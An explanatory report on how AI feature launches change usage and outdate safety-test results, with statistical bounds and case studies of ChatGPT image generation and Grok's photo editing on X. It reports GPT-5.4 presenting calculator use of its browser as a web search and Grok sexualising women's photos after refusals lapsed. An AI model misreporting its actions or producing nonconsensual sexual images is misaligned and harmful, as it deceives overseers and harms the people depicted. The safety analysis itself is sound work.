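# New AI features, sudden shifts in use, and the safety tests that miss them

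## How a launch can outdate a safety test

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell products built around large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to requests. Most people use the underlying model only through a product, which adds standing instructions, filters, an interface and often tools such as a web browser or an image generator. Before a release, developers test how often the model does things their policies forbid, and the larger companies publish the results in a report called a system card. After the release, the developer may add voice, memory or picture editing, or make an existing ability easier to use, and people may take up new uses within days. After such a launch, the published results may describe conditions that no longer hold.

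### What a safety test measures

A safety test consists of a set of requests, the replies to them, and a human or automatic grader that marks each reply as allowed or forbidden. The share of forbidden replies is the failure rate, which depends heavily on who picks the requests and how. To test GPT-6 Astra, whose system card dates from September 2026, OpenAI used challenging requests from production traffic, meaning the requests that real users send to a released product, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

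Test sets like these are deliberately hard, because a random sample of ordinary requests would contain very few that tempt a model into anything forbidden. The resulting failure rate therefore applies to the hard set and not to daily use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rates for several OpenAI models. GPT-5, from August 2025, produced forbidden sexual content on 5.4% of the challenging prompts and in about 69 of every 100,000 replies in ChatGPT, a rate nearly eighty times lower. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, which is more awkward than the expected gap between them. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. For extremist content, four successive models had no failures on the challenging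 prompts, but their rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. The lowest of those figures rests on a handful of replies at most, but with every model at zero, the test could not have shown a difference of any size between them.

Software engineers, who have worked on this problem for decades, call the probability of each kind of request the operational profile. More plainly, it is the usage mix, the share of all requests that belongs to each kind of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this mix can matter, using two reading tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice ones. Those figures imply a success rate of 87% if nine requests in ten resemble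 BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, but 59% if the proportions are reversed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84%, so the same change in use would lower its success rate by only about five points. These tests measure wrong answers rather than forbidden outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to both, so a change in use does the most damage when a model performs much better on some kinds of request than on others.

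### Three things a launch can change

A launch can change how many requests people make, what they ask for, and which system answers. All three need watching together in a case like the surge of image-making in ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but each affects a safety test differently.

More requests produce more failures even when the failure rate stays the same, so the harm can double while a test result remains accurate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a product that answers a million requests a day will produce 1,000 failures a day on average, and at two million requests it will produce 2,000. The chance of having no failures also shrinks as requests increase. If failures occur independently, that chance is (1 − r)^N for a failure rate r and N requests. At 0.1%, it is about 37% over 1,000 requests and 14% over 2,000.

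Developers can guess from similar products what mix of requests a new feature will bring, but *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact usage profile before software reaches the market. Requests also drift without a launch. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while samples from different periods averaged 0.54. The researchers also trained small models on older prompts. These lost 44% of head-to-head comparisons against models whose training data extended into the later period, and won 37%. The comparisons measured answer quality, so they don't show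 how safety failures would change.

There is some evidence that gradual drift matters less for safety. Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates by feeding past ChatGPT conversations to a newer model, then checked how much the age of the conversations had skewed the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations alone would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at worst, which is tolerable when failure rates differ between categories by a factor of hundreds. But the researchers warn against taking this as evidence that forecasts would hold up after a sudden change in what a model can do. A feature launch is such a change, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists a major product change and a new tool release among the events after which old conversations may no longer match new use.

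The system that answers can change even when the model inside it stays the same. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards (refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop forbidden outputs) that blocked tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A failure rate measured on one is a poor guide to the other. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the safeguards affected outside tests of Fable 5. The product handed some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. It refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI, which published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Another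 firm, Artificial Analysis, kept the substitute's answers, so its scores blended two models. These are fair measurements of a product, but nobody could recover the underlying model's score from the blend.

The system around a model can also make a product worse than the model itself. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) analysed a system in which three models read the same page of chemical hazard warnings and a voting step merges their answers. They calculated that if the voting step fails on 0.1% of requests, the whole system fails on 3.6–6.2%. If the voting step fails on 5%, the range rises to 8.3–10.8%. The models are the same in both calculations, so no test of the models alone would reveal the difference.

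This happened with OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-5.4. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such replies per 100,000 and later counted 35.2. They had tested the same model, and they attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product, and a smaller part to changes in the conversations.

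### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer tests a product and finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a ceiling for it. If each request fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests the ceiling is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call it a 95% upper confidence bound: if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such run of tests in twenty would come out clean.

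Doctors have long used the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had been reporting complication rates of zero, for use with more than 30 patients. For language models, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact version of the calculation to harmful outputs. That version sets both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate and splits the 5% chance of error between them, which raises the upper bound for 3,000 clean tests to about 0.12%. The lower bound stays at zero because a clean run cannot distinguish a harmless system from one that fails slightly less often than the upper bound.

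*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) repeats an old warning from software engineering that it takes a very large number of trials to show that a failure is very rare. Showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, for example, takes 300,000 tests without a failure. In use, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies. A model with that rate would get through 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a single failure about 87% of the time.

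The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Tunctürk and colleagues tested each model on nine chemical substances, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini made no errors in its 90 runs, so the rule would put its failure rate below 3.3%. But ten runs on the same substance are close to one test repeated ten times. If each substance counts as only one test, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28%. The researchers say the effective number of tests is somewhere between 9 and 90, and they also did not choose the substances at random. A safety test that rewords fifty basic requests sixty times each has the same weakness, even though it contains 3,000 prompts.

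In September 2026, OpenAI described its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Adding a new use to the old ones

Now let a launch bring in a new kind of use. Write w for its share of all requests after the launch, p for the failure rate on the old uses and q for the failure rate on the new one. The overall failure rate is

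r = (1 − w)p + wq

which is the simplest case of the usage-weighted sum that both Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues and Tunctürk and colleagues use. Subtracting p from each side leaves r − p = w(q − p). A launch therefore raises the overall rate when the new use fails more often than the old ones, and lowers it when the new use fails less often.

With the 3,000 clean tests, p is at most 0.1%. If the new use grows to 8% of requests and fails 1% of the time, it contributes 0.08 × 1%, or 0.08%, to the overall failure rate. The old uses contribute at most 0.92 × 0.1%, or 0.092%, so the overall bound rises to about 0.17%. At these rates, the new use produces nearly half of the failures from 8% of the requests.

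That calculation needs a value for q, which has to come from testing the new use. The table holds the share at 8% and the old ceiling at 0.1%, and varies only the number of clean tests of the new use.

| Clean tests of the new use | Ceiling on q | Ceiling on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.49% |
| None | 100% | 8.1% |

With no tests of the new use, the only safe upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.092% plus the whole 8%. Nobody expects every request of a new kind to fail, and a developer may have good grounds for a lower guess, such as experience with a similar feature, but 3,000 tests of other uses don't justify one. Even a best estimate, rather than a ceiling, can be high. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate of each class of requests as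 1/(t + 2) after t tests, which is one half for an untested class and would make the overall rate in the example about 4%. Its method recalculates the risk whenever monitoring shows that the usage mix has changed, and prescribes further tests to reduce it again. Sixty tests of the new use without a failure, a very small number for a large developer, would lower the ceiling from 8.1% to below 0.5%.

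The 0.17% total is safe but probably pessimistic, because adding two 95% ceilings gives a more cautious figure than a single 95% ceiling would. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out this drawback of the 3/n rule. If both rates were exactly at their ceilings, both sets of tests would come out clean only once in 400 tries.

Traffic usually grows at the same time as its mix changes, and percentages alone can then mislead. If a product gets a million requests a day, all of old kinds, and a launch adds 87,000 of a new kind, the new kind makes up 8% of requests and total traffic has grown by less than 9%. With every failure rate at its ceiling, expected failures rise from 1,000 a day to about 1,870. If total traffic then doubles with the same mix, expected failures also double, to about 3,740 a day, while the overall failure rate stays at 0.17%.

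These calculations depend on assumptions that a real launch can break. The 0.1% ceiling on the old uses holds only if testers drew their 3,000 requests at random from the old traffic. As the OpenAI figures show, most safety tests use hand-picked hard cases, and a test with no failures on those only puts a ceiling on the failure rate for similar hard cases. Ordinary requests may be safer, but the formula can't show that. The ceiling also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the true ceiling after 3,000 apparently clean tests is 0.2%.

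The most easily forgotten assumption is that the system handling the old uses has not changed. A launch that adds memory, rewrites the standing instructions or relaxes a filter can change the reply to a request users were already sending a year earlier. Memory creates a further problem because it lets one conversation affect the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and say that memory and tool use across tasks need different models of failure. Once the system has changed, the upper bound on p no longer holds, nor does anything that depended on it, and the formula gives no bound below 100% until somebody tests the new system. Rerunning the 3,000 old requests on the changed product without any failures would restore the 0.1% bound for the old uses, but the new use would still need its own tests.

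## Image generation in ChatGPT, from March 2025

Before March 2025, ChatGPT made pictures by passing a written description to DALL·E 3, a separate OpenAI model. On 25 March, OpenAI switched image generation to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, lists as new the ability to make pictures that could pass for photographs, include legible text in them, and transform pictures that users upload.

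Within about a day of the release, people were posting family photographs, film scenes and internet memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*. On 26 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users would have to wait for the feature because demand had exceeded the company's expectations. The next day he announced temporary limits on how many pictures each user could make, to relieve OpenAI's overloaded chips. On 31 March, around the time free users received the feature, he reported that ChatGPT had added one million users in the previous hour. After its launch in November 2022, ChatGPT had taken five days to gain its first million.

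Altman's figure counts new users rather than images, and it covers only one hour in the middle of a craze, which makes it weak evidence about the weeks that followed. Finding out whether the mix of uses had changed required sorting requests by type, and only OpenAI could do that for the whole product.

### How far use moved

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenAI and Harvard, provided the first public count. It used a language model to sort a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product by topic. Multimedia, which includes image-making, rose from 2% of messages to just over 7% in the year to July 2025. It spiked in April, after the image launch, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Some of the April requests were a passing fashion, but in July the share was still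 more than three times what it had been a year earlier.

The number of multimedia messages grew about twentyfold while their share of all messages grew about three and a half times, because ChatGPT itself was growing. TechSpot, citing the same study, reports that users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and over 2.6 billion in June 2025. Multiplying those totals by the shares gives roughly 9 million multimedia messages a day at the start and more than 180 million at the end. At a constant failure rate, the number of failures would also have grown about twentyfold.

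Shares and counts can also move in opposite directions. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to around 5% over the same year, but the number of daily technical messages more than doubled, from about 54 million to about 130 million. Similarly, if students stop asking for homework help in the summer, the multimedia share rises even though nobody makes an extra picture. With multimedia at 7% of messages and tutoring at 10%, a halving of tutoring alone would lift multimedia to about 7.4%.

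### How OpenAI samples and sorts messages

OpenAI has turned the study into a regular public data series called OpenAI Signals. According to the guide to version 1.0, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month from the consumer product, beginning in July 2024. The company weights the messages so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic. If the last week of March 2025 carried a third of that month's messages, it would receive a third of the weight, even if OpenAI's logging had captured too few messages from that week.

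Software removes identifying details from the messages, and a language model then assigns each message one of 24 topic labels, using earlier messages in the conversation as context. Researchers do not read the messages. Before publishing the counts, OpenAI adds random noise so that nobody can work back from the statistics to a particular message, a technique called differential privacy. The amount of noise depends on how much one message could change the published figures. A message can appear in up to 21 breakdowns with a weight of at most 1.5, so its largest combined effect is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. OpenAI's formula then gives a standard deviation of roughly 20 messages for the noise, or less once the company allows for sampling, which is small compared with a monthly count of about 7,000 multimedia messages.

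Ordinary sampling error is larger but still small. If the true share is 7%, a random sample of 100,000 messages gives an estimate within about 0.16 percentage points of it 95% of the time, so chance cannot explain a rise from 2% to 7%. Sampling error becomes a problem for small groups. A country that supplies 1% of the sample has only about 1,000 messages a month, and a share of 10% there could be off by nearly two points either way.

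A bigger difficulty is that the Multimedia category mixes different kinds of request. It combines three labels, for creating an image, analysing an image, and generating or finding other media. OpenAI's examples of the last include slides for a conference, a spreadsheet for mortgage payments and a podcast recommendation. No label covers editing an uploaded picture. The classifier probably files most such requests under image creation, which OpenAI defines as drawing something from the user's description. A request to put a real person's photograph into a new scene would then be counted with a request for an astronaut on a unicorn, although using the photograph carries additional risks. The data also count messages rather than pictures, so someone who requests a portrait and then four corrections adds five messages to the total.

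Outsiders have few ways to check the sorting. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, objects that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and that the human judges often disagreed with each other. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate paper with the same main title, object more broadly that OpenAI releases only summary statistics, which nobody else can re-analyse, and that a fixed list of topics captures the uses its designers expected better than others. When they ran a slightly modified version of OpenAI's classifier for users' intentions, human labellers agreed with only 35% of its self-expression labels. They did not find this for multimedia, and a request to draw something is much easier to recognise than self-expression. Still, this kind of error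 would easily inflate a small category, because even a small share of the messages in the large categories, if mislabelled, would add many messages to the small one.

The series covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. OpenAI (2026) reported in February that it also leaves out users who have declared an age under 18 and users who have opted out of training on their conversations. The missing teenagers are the most serious gap for image safety, because OpenAI runs extra safeguards for them and the public data don't show how many pictures they make.

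### Tying the jump to the launch

The launch very likely caused most of the April spike, which came right after it and in the category it should have affected. Altman's announcements also show that OpenAI was struggling to meet demand for pictures in particular. The size of the effect is much less certain, partly because the public series is monthly. Suppose the multimedia share was 3% until 24 March and jumped to 10% the next day. With equal traffic every day, the published series would show 3% for February, 4.6% for March and 10% for April, so a one-day jump would look like steady growth over two months.

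In April 2025, OpenAI also released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and expanded ChatGPT's memory. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, links a rise in messages per user that month to the release of the two models. They could study uploaded pictures as part of their reasoning, and people enjoyed asking them to guess where a photograph had been taken. OpenAI counts image analysis as multimedia, so some of the April spike may belong to those models, even though better reasoning would not obviously make people want to generate more images.

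Limits on image generation distort the figures in the other direction. People who have used up their daily allowance stop asking, so the recorded share of image requests understates demand. When OpenAI relaxes a limit, that share can rise even if demand has not changed.

Free access widened in the same weeks, so the people using the feature also changed. A newcomer who signed up to make a Ghibli portrait raises the multimedia share even if existing users' habits stay the same. For other kinds of use, the economists could separate the effect of new users from that of changing habits. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages, for instance, came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. A similar breakdown for images would show whether the launch changed people's habits or brought in new people.

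Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70% over roughly the same year, and most image requests presumably fall in that category. Users also try more kinds of tasks over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as they had at the start. Those users joined between October 2025 and May 2026, but if earlier ones behaved similarly, many people who joined in 2024 would have found the image tool by the following summer without any launch.

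For a safety test, the size of a jump matters more than its cause, because a forbidden picture does the same harm whether a new or an existing user asked for it. The cause matters to a developer that wants to predict how the next launch will change use, and OpenAI could estimate it better than anyone has publicly. For about a week, paying users had the new feature and most free users did not. Comparing the two groups' picture requests day by day would remove much of the effect of other events, since o3 and the memory expansion arrived later. The files in version 1.0 of Signals don't allow this comparison because they break down topics by month, age group, typical gender of first names and whether the message concerned work, but not by plan.

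Outsiders can also study conversations that users donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 202,590 dated conversations. That averages about 5,200 conversations a month, so if the share about multimedia rose from 2% to 7%, the monthly number would rise from roughly 100 to 360. That increase would be large enough to detect and perhaps to date to the week. The volunteers do paid online tasks and are not typical users. The researchers also warn that ChatGPT's features changed so quickly during the period that they can't fully separate what users learned from what the product encouraged.

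OpenAI has suggested a similar effect for a later launch, but the evidence for a step change is much weaker. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, reports that multimedia had risen to 7.8% of messages since the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and to more than one in ten in countries such as Brazil and Colombia. It also describes a consistent rise since the start of the year, so the growth began before the launch, and 7.8% is less than a percentage point above the level of July 2025. The two figures come from different data releases, which may not cover exactly the same users. Even so, the number of multimedia messages must have grown a good deal, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and OpenAI now speaks of more than a billion people. If each user sent as many messages as before, multimedia messages rose by more than half.

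OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the latest release, dates from 26 October and extends the series to September 2026. It includes the first weeks after OpenAI's 8 September safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.5, but one month of data after a launch is too little to tell a passing fashion from a lasting change.

Two other launches in 2025 produced a similar rush, but the public figures count users and downloads rather than kinds of request. Google added an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana to its Gemini app in August and reported more than ten million new users soon afterwards. Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025) notes that Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store by mid-September. The timing suggests that the image editor may have caused the rise, but download rankings don't show what people did with the app. OpenAI's Sora,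 an app for making and sharing short AI videos, opened by invitation on 30 September and passed a million downloads in less than five days. In October OpenAI stopped it from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after users had made disrespectful videos of him. Sora's launch repeated the surge of March 2025, but because the app was new, it had no existing mix of uses to change.

### What OpenAI tested before the launch

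OpenAI published its addendum on the day of the launch, so it reflects what the company knew before the rush. It describes several layers of safeguards. The chat model could refuse a request without calling the image tool. If it called the tool, classifiers checked the prompt, including any uploaded image, and could block it. After the tool made a picture, further classifiers looked for sexual images of children, and a separate model trained on OpenAI's content policies checked whether the picture should be withheld. OpenAI applied more restrictions to users it believed to be under 18.

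OpenAI tested these layers with prompts from three sources. It turned thousands of conversations between outside red teamers and the system into an automatic test it could rerun. It also generated thousands of synthetic conversations to probe each part of its policies, and used written prompts that reflected what it called "real-world scenarios".

OpenAI calculated two scores for each set, first with the filters alone and then with the filters and the chat model's refusals together. The safety score is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the policies. The helpfulness score is the share in which it did not wrongly refuse a permitted request.

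| Test set | Safety, filters only | Safety, all safeguards | Helpfulness, filters only | Helpfulness, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| "Real-world scenarios" | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

With all safeguards on, the system produced unsafe output in 2.9% of the human red-teaming cases, 2.5% of the automated ones and 6.8% of the real-world scenarios. The real-world rate was the highest, even though red teamers deliberately try to break the system. OpenAI does not explain why. Adding the chat model's refusals cut unsafe outputs on the human red-teaming set from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The same refusals changed almost nothing on the real-world scenarios. The chat model may have been refusing prompts that looked like attacks while accepting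 ordinary-looking prompts that also led to forbidden pictures.

The 6.8% still does not estimate how often ChatGPT produced forbidden pictures in April 2025, because OpenAI drew the scenarios from its safety categories, such as violence and sexual content. They leave out the harmless portraits and birthday cards that make up much of real use. OpenAI described the set as representative of what the system would encounter in production, but the feature had no production traffic yet, and the addendum does not explain how OpenAI estimated the mix of requests.

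The set contained only text prompts, although OpenAI had listed transforming uploaded pictures as the first new source of risk. This gap matters because of how people then used the feature. If half of the requests in the sensitive categories came with an uploaded picture, the 6.8% result would apply only to the text half and contribute 3.4 points to the overall rate of unsafe outputs. The uploads could add anything from zero to 50 points, and the scenario test could not narrow that range.

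OpenAI's synthetic conversations included some with uploaded images, and its outside testers were free to try uploads. But the overall score of 97.5% for the synthetic set combines conversations with and without images, so the score on uploads alone could be much worse if they made up a small part of the set. If one conversation in ten contained an upload and the text conversations never failed, the 2.5% of unsafe outputs overall would mean a failure rate of 25% on uploads. The real rate was probably far lower, but a separate score for uploads would have shown what it was.

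### Checking photographs of people

OpenAI separately tested one upload safeguard, a classifier that judged whether a photograph showed a child. It needed the classifier because it had decided not to allow edits to realistic pictures of children at launch. On close to 4,000 test images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photographs with children, and 80% of the images it labelled "child" did show one. OpenAI had tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases and expected it to misjudge some younger-looking adults.

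The 80% depends on the mix of pictures in the test, which had 1,113 photographs of children and 919 of adults. The classifier did not label about 22% of the adults as adults. If it labelled all of those as children, and only one photograph in ten in real use showed a child, then out of 100 photographs it would correctly flag about 10 children and wrongly flag about 20 adults. Only a third of its "child" labels would be right. The classifier would be no worse at telling children from adults, but users would see many more mistaken refusals for every correct one.

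Failing to detect a child is the more serious error, and the number of misses grows with use. If the 3% miss rate held in practice, about 30,000 of every million uploaded photographs of children would pass this check. Other filters would still examine the request and the finished picture, and most parents who want a cartoon of their family mean no harm. But OpenAI banned edits to photographs of children at launch, which suggests that it did not want to rely on those other filters until it had more experience.

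The launch also changed some of OpenAI's rules for judging whether a picture is safe. With DALL·E, the company had tried to prevent all pictures of public figures. ChatGPT could now depict adult public figures unless they had opted out, though OpenAI still prohibited sexual or hateful images and other violations of its policies. A satirical picture of a president, for example, would have counted as a failure under the old rule but as a correct answer under the new one. Comparing an old DALL·E failure rate with a new one therefore measures progress only if both sets of pictures are marked by the same rules.

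### Living artists and studio styles

The most popular use of the new feature, making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, did not count as a failure because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, a precaution that it described as conservative and linked to concerns in the creative community. But it told reporters during the surge that it permitted broader studio styles. ChatGPT was therefore supposed to refuse a request that named Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's living co-founder and the director of its best-known films, even though a user could get much the same picture by naming the studio.

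OpenAI's policy protected the styles of living artists but not those of studios, so it allowed the Ghibli pictures that critics objected to. OpenAI had some reason for this distinction. A studio's look comes from many people over many years, and copyright generally protects particular drawings and characters rather than a style. A ban on every recognisable style would also block a great deal of ordinary illustration. But the policy protected living artists because a machine might imitate their work without their consent, and that concern still applies when a prompt names their employer instead.

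Better test prompts would not have revealed this problem. Even a perfect sample of the requests people were about to make would have produced thousands of Ghibli portraits, all marked as safe. But a forecast of how people would use the feature could have shown OpenAI before the launch that the studio exception was about to become the most visible part of its policy.

### The image safety reports of 2026

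OpenAI had more than a year of real use to learn from when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0. The *System Card* (2026) for that launch, dated 21 April, reports that OpenAI had moved its tests from matching pictures to a list of forbidden topics towards judging whether the result could do real harm. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and obtained 3,112 images. An automatic grader judged that 685 of them, or 22%, broke the policies. The check on finished images caught 598 of the 685, and the check on prompts caught 60 more. The remaining 27 would have reached the user.

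The new product also had a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before generating an image. On the same prompts, this mode produced forbidden images only 6.7% of the time, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the filters caught only 87.5% of those images, against 96.1% in the standard mode, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious cases and only the difficult ones reached the filters. In both modes, forbidden images that got past the filters made up a little under 0.9% of all images. A developer that tested the filters with one model and then used them with another would have misjudged how many forbidden images they would catch.

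OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, compares the main new model with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The share of prompts that ended with an unsafe image on the user's screen fell from 1.64% to 1.09%. A second new model, Flare, scored 1.41%. OpenAI states that none of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which suits a comparison of two systems on the same prompts because it uses only the prompts on which their results differ. When both systems fail very rarely, there are few such prompts, so a modest advantage for one system could easily be luck.

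The results for single categories are even less certain. For extremism, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image in 2.56% of cases, and both new models showed none. Based on the published percentages, the test set could be as small as 39 prompts, in which case the improvement would be a single image. With no failures in 39 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 7.4%. For wrongdoing such as fraud, the rate of unsafe images rose from 2.45% to 2.86%, an increase OpenAI also treats as insignificant.

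OpenAI cautions in its reports on Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that its prompts do not represent production traffic. The rates also depend on the test. In April, Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% of images on one set of adversarial prompts. In September, OpenAI reported a rate of 1.64% for the same product on another set. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters between the two tests, and any of these could account for the difference. The higher rate therefore does not show that the product became less safe over the summer, and the fall from 2.9% in the human red-teaming test of 2025 to 1.09% in 2026 should not be read as a measure of progress.

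In a footnote to its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI stated that launching image generation had triggered no additional evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing whether a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI relied on the tests it had originally run on GPT-4o, before the public could make images with it. But in the same document, it warned that without safeguards the feature could supply schematics and instructions for making weapons. OpenAI's rules for re-testing did not require it to measure how good those schematics were.

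OpenAI did test this risk for Images 2.0. It asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make a dangerous substance, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then decided to treat the model as highly capable in biology and wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. The 2025 feature may not have been able to produce equally useful diagrams, because Images 2.0 had much more knowledge of the world and was better at dense text. Still, a risk that OpenAI had named but not tested in 2025 was real enough a year later to require new safeguards.

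For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a test that used biology and cybersecurity questions designed for language models. The image model had to draw a page containing its working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither new model reached the company's threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards. Testing for cybersecurity was a change from April, when the company had argued that image models posed no meaningful risk there because they cannot create and run code. Answering exam questions is a different ability from drawing a diagram that a novice can follow, so a low score on the September test would not by itself overturn what the expert found in April.

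## The one-click photo editing button for Grok on X

ChatGPT's image launch in March 2025 let people make kinds of pictures that ChatGPT could not make before. Nine months later, image-making surged on X (formerly Twitter) after a launch that mostly made an existing ability easier to access. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Grok has a public account on X, and when a user tags it in a reply, it answers in the same thread, where anyone can see the request and the result.

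In late December 2025, X added an "Edit image" button to the pictures users had posted. Anyone could click it, type a change and get an altered picture back within seconds. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that the button was on by default, people could not opt out, and they received no notice when somebody edited their photographs. PetaPixel quotes users complaining about the button on 24 December and a 25 December post from Musk inviting people to try it, although The Independent dates the launch to 29 December. The button came to the mobile app first and had reached the website by 26 December, when Roboin published *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025).

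### An ability older than the button

Grok had been undressing women in photographs since at least the spring. In May, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) described how users replied to a woman's picture with "remove her clothes" and Grok posted a version of her in a bikini or lingerie. After that report, Grok began to refuse such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The refusals either did not last or did not cover every wording. In June, a post on X about the same behaviour drew more than 27 million views, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

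People could do this without X, but it took more work. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process into four steps: find a capable tool, get a photograph of the target, generate the new picture in private, and post it publicly. On X, the photograph was already in the thread and Grok posted its own output, so one short reply replaced all four steps.

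Part of the surge may also have come from a change in Grok itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that in late December Grok had apparently begun fulfilling a large number of requests to modify other people's pictures. xAI did not answer reporters' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had relaxed a filter that month.

### How far use moved

On 31 December Musk posted Grok images of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, used daily counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a roughly fourteenfold increase.

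The dates suggest that the button alone did not cause the surge. People had the button for about seven of the first nine days, 22 to 30 December. Even if Grok had posted nothing on the first two days, its average over the other seven would have been about 45,000 images a day, an eleventh of the later rate. Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, traces the surge to users who discovered that they could tag Grok under a picture, which did not require the button. The counts cover images that Grok's account posted and do not separate button edits from tagged requests.

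Musk's posts showed a huge audience what to ask for, and every public reply from Grok gave other users a prompt to copy. Publicity therefore probably did more than the button to increase use. But it could do so that quickly only because making a request took a few words and was free at the time.

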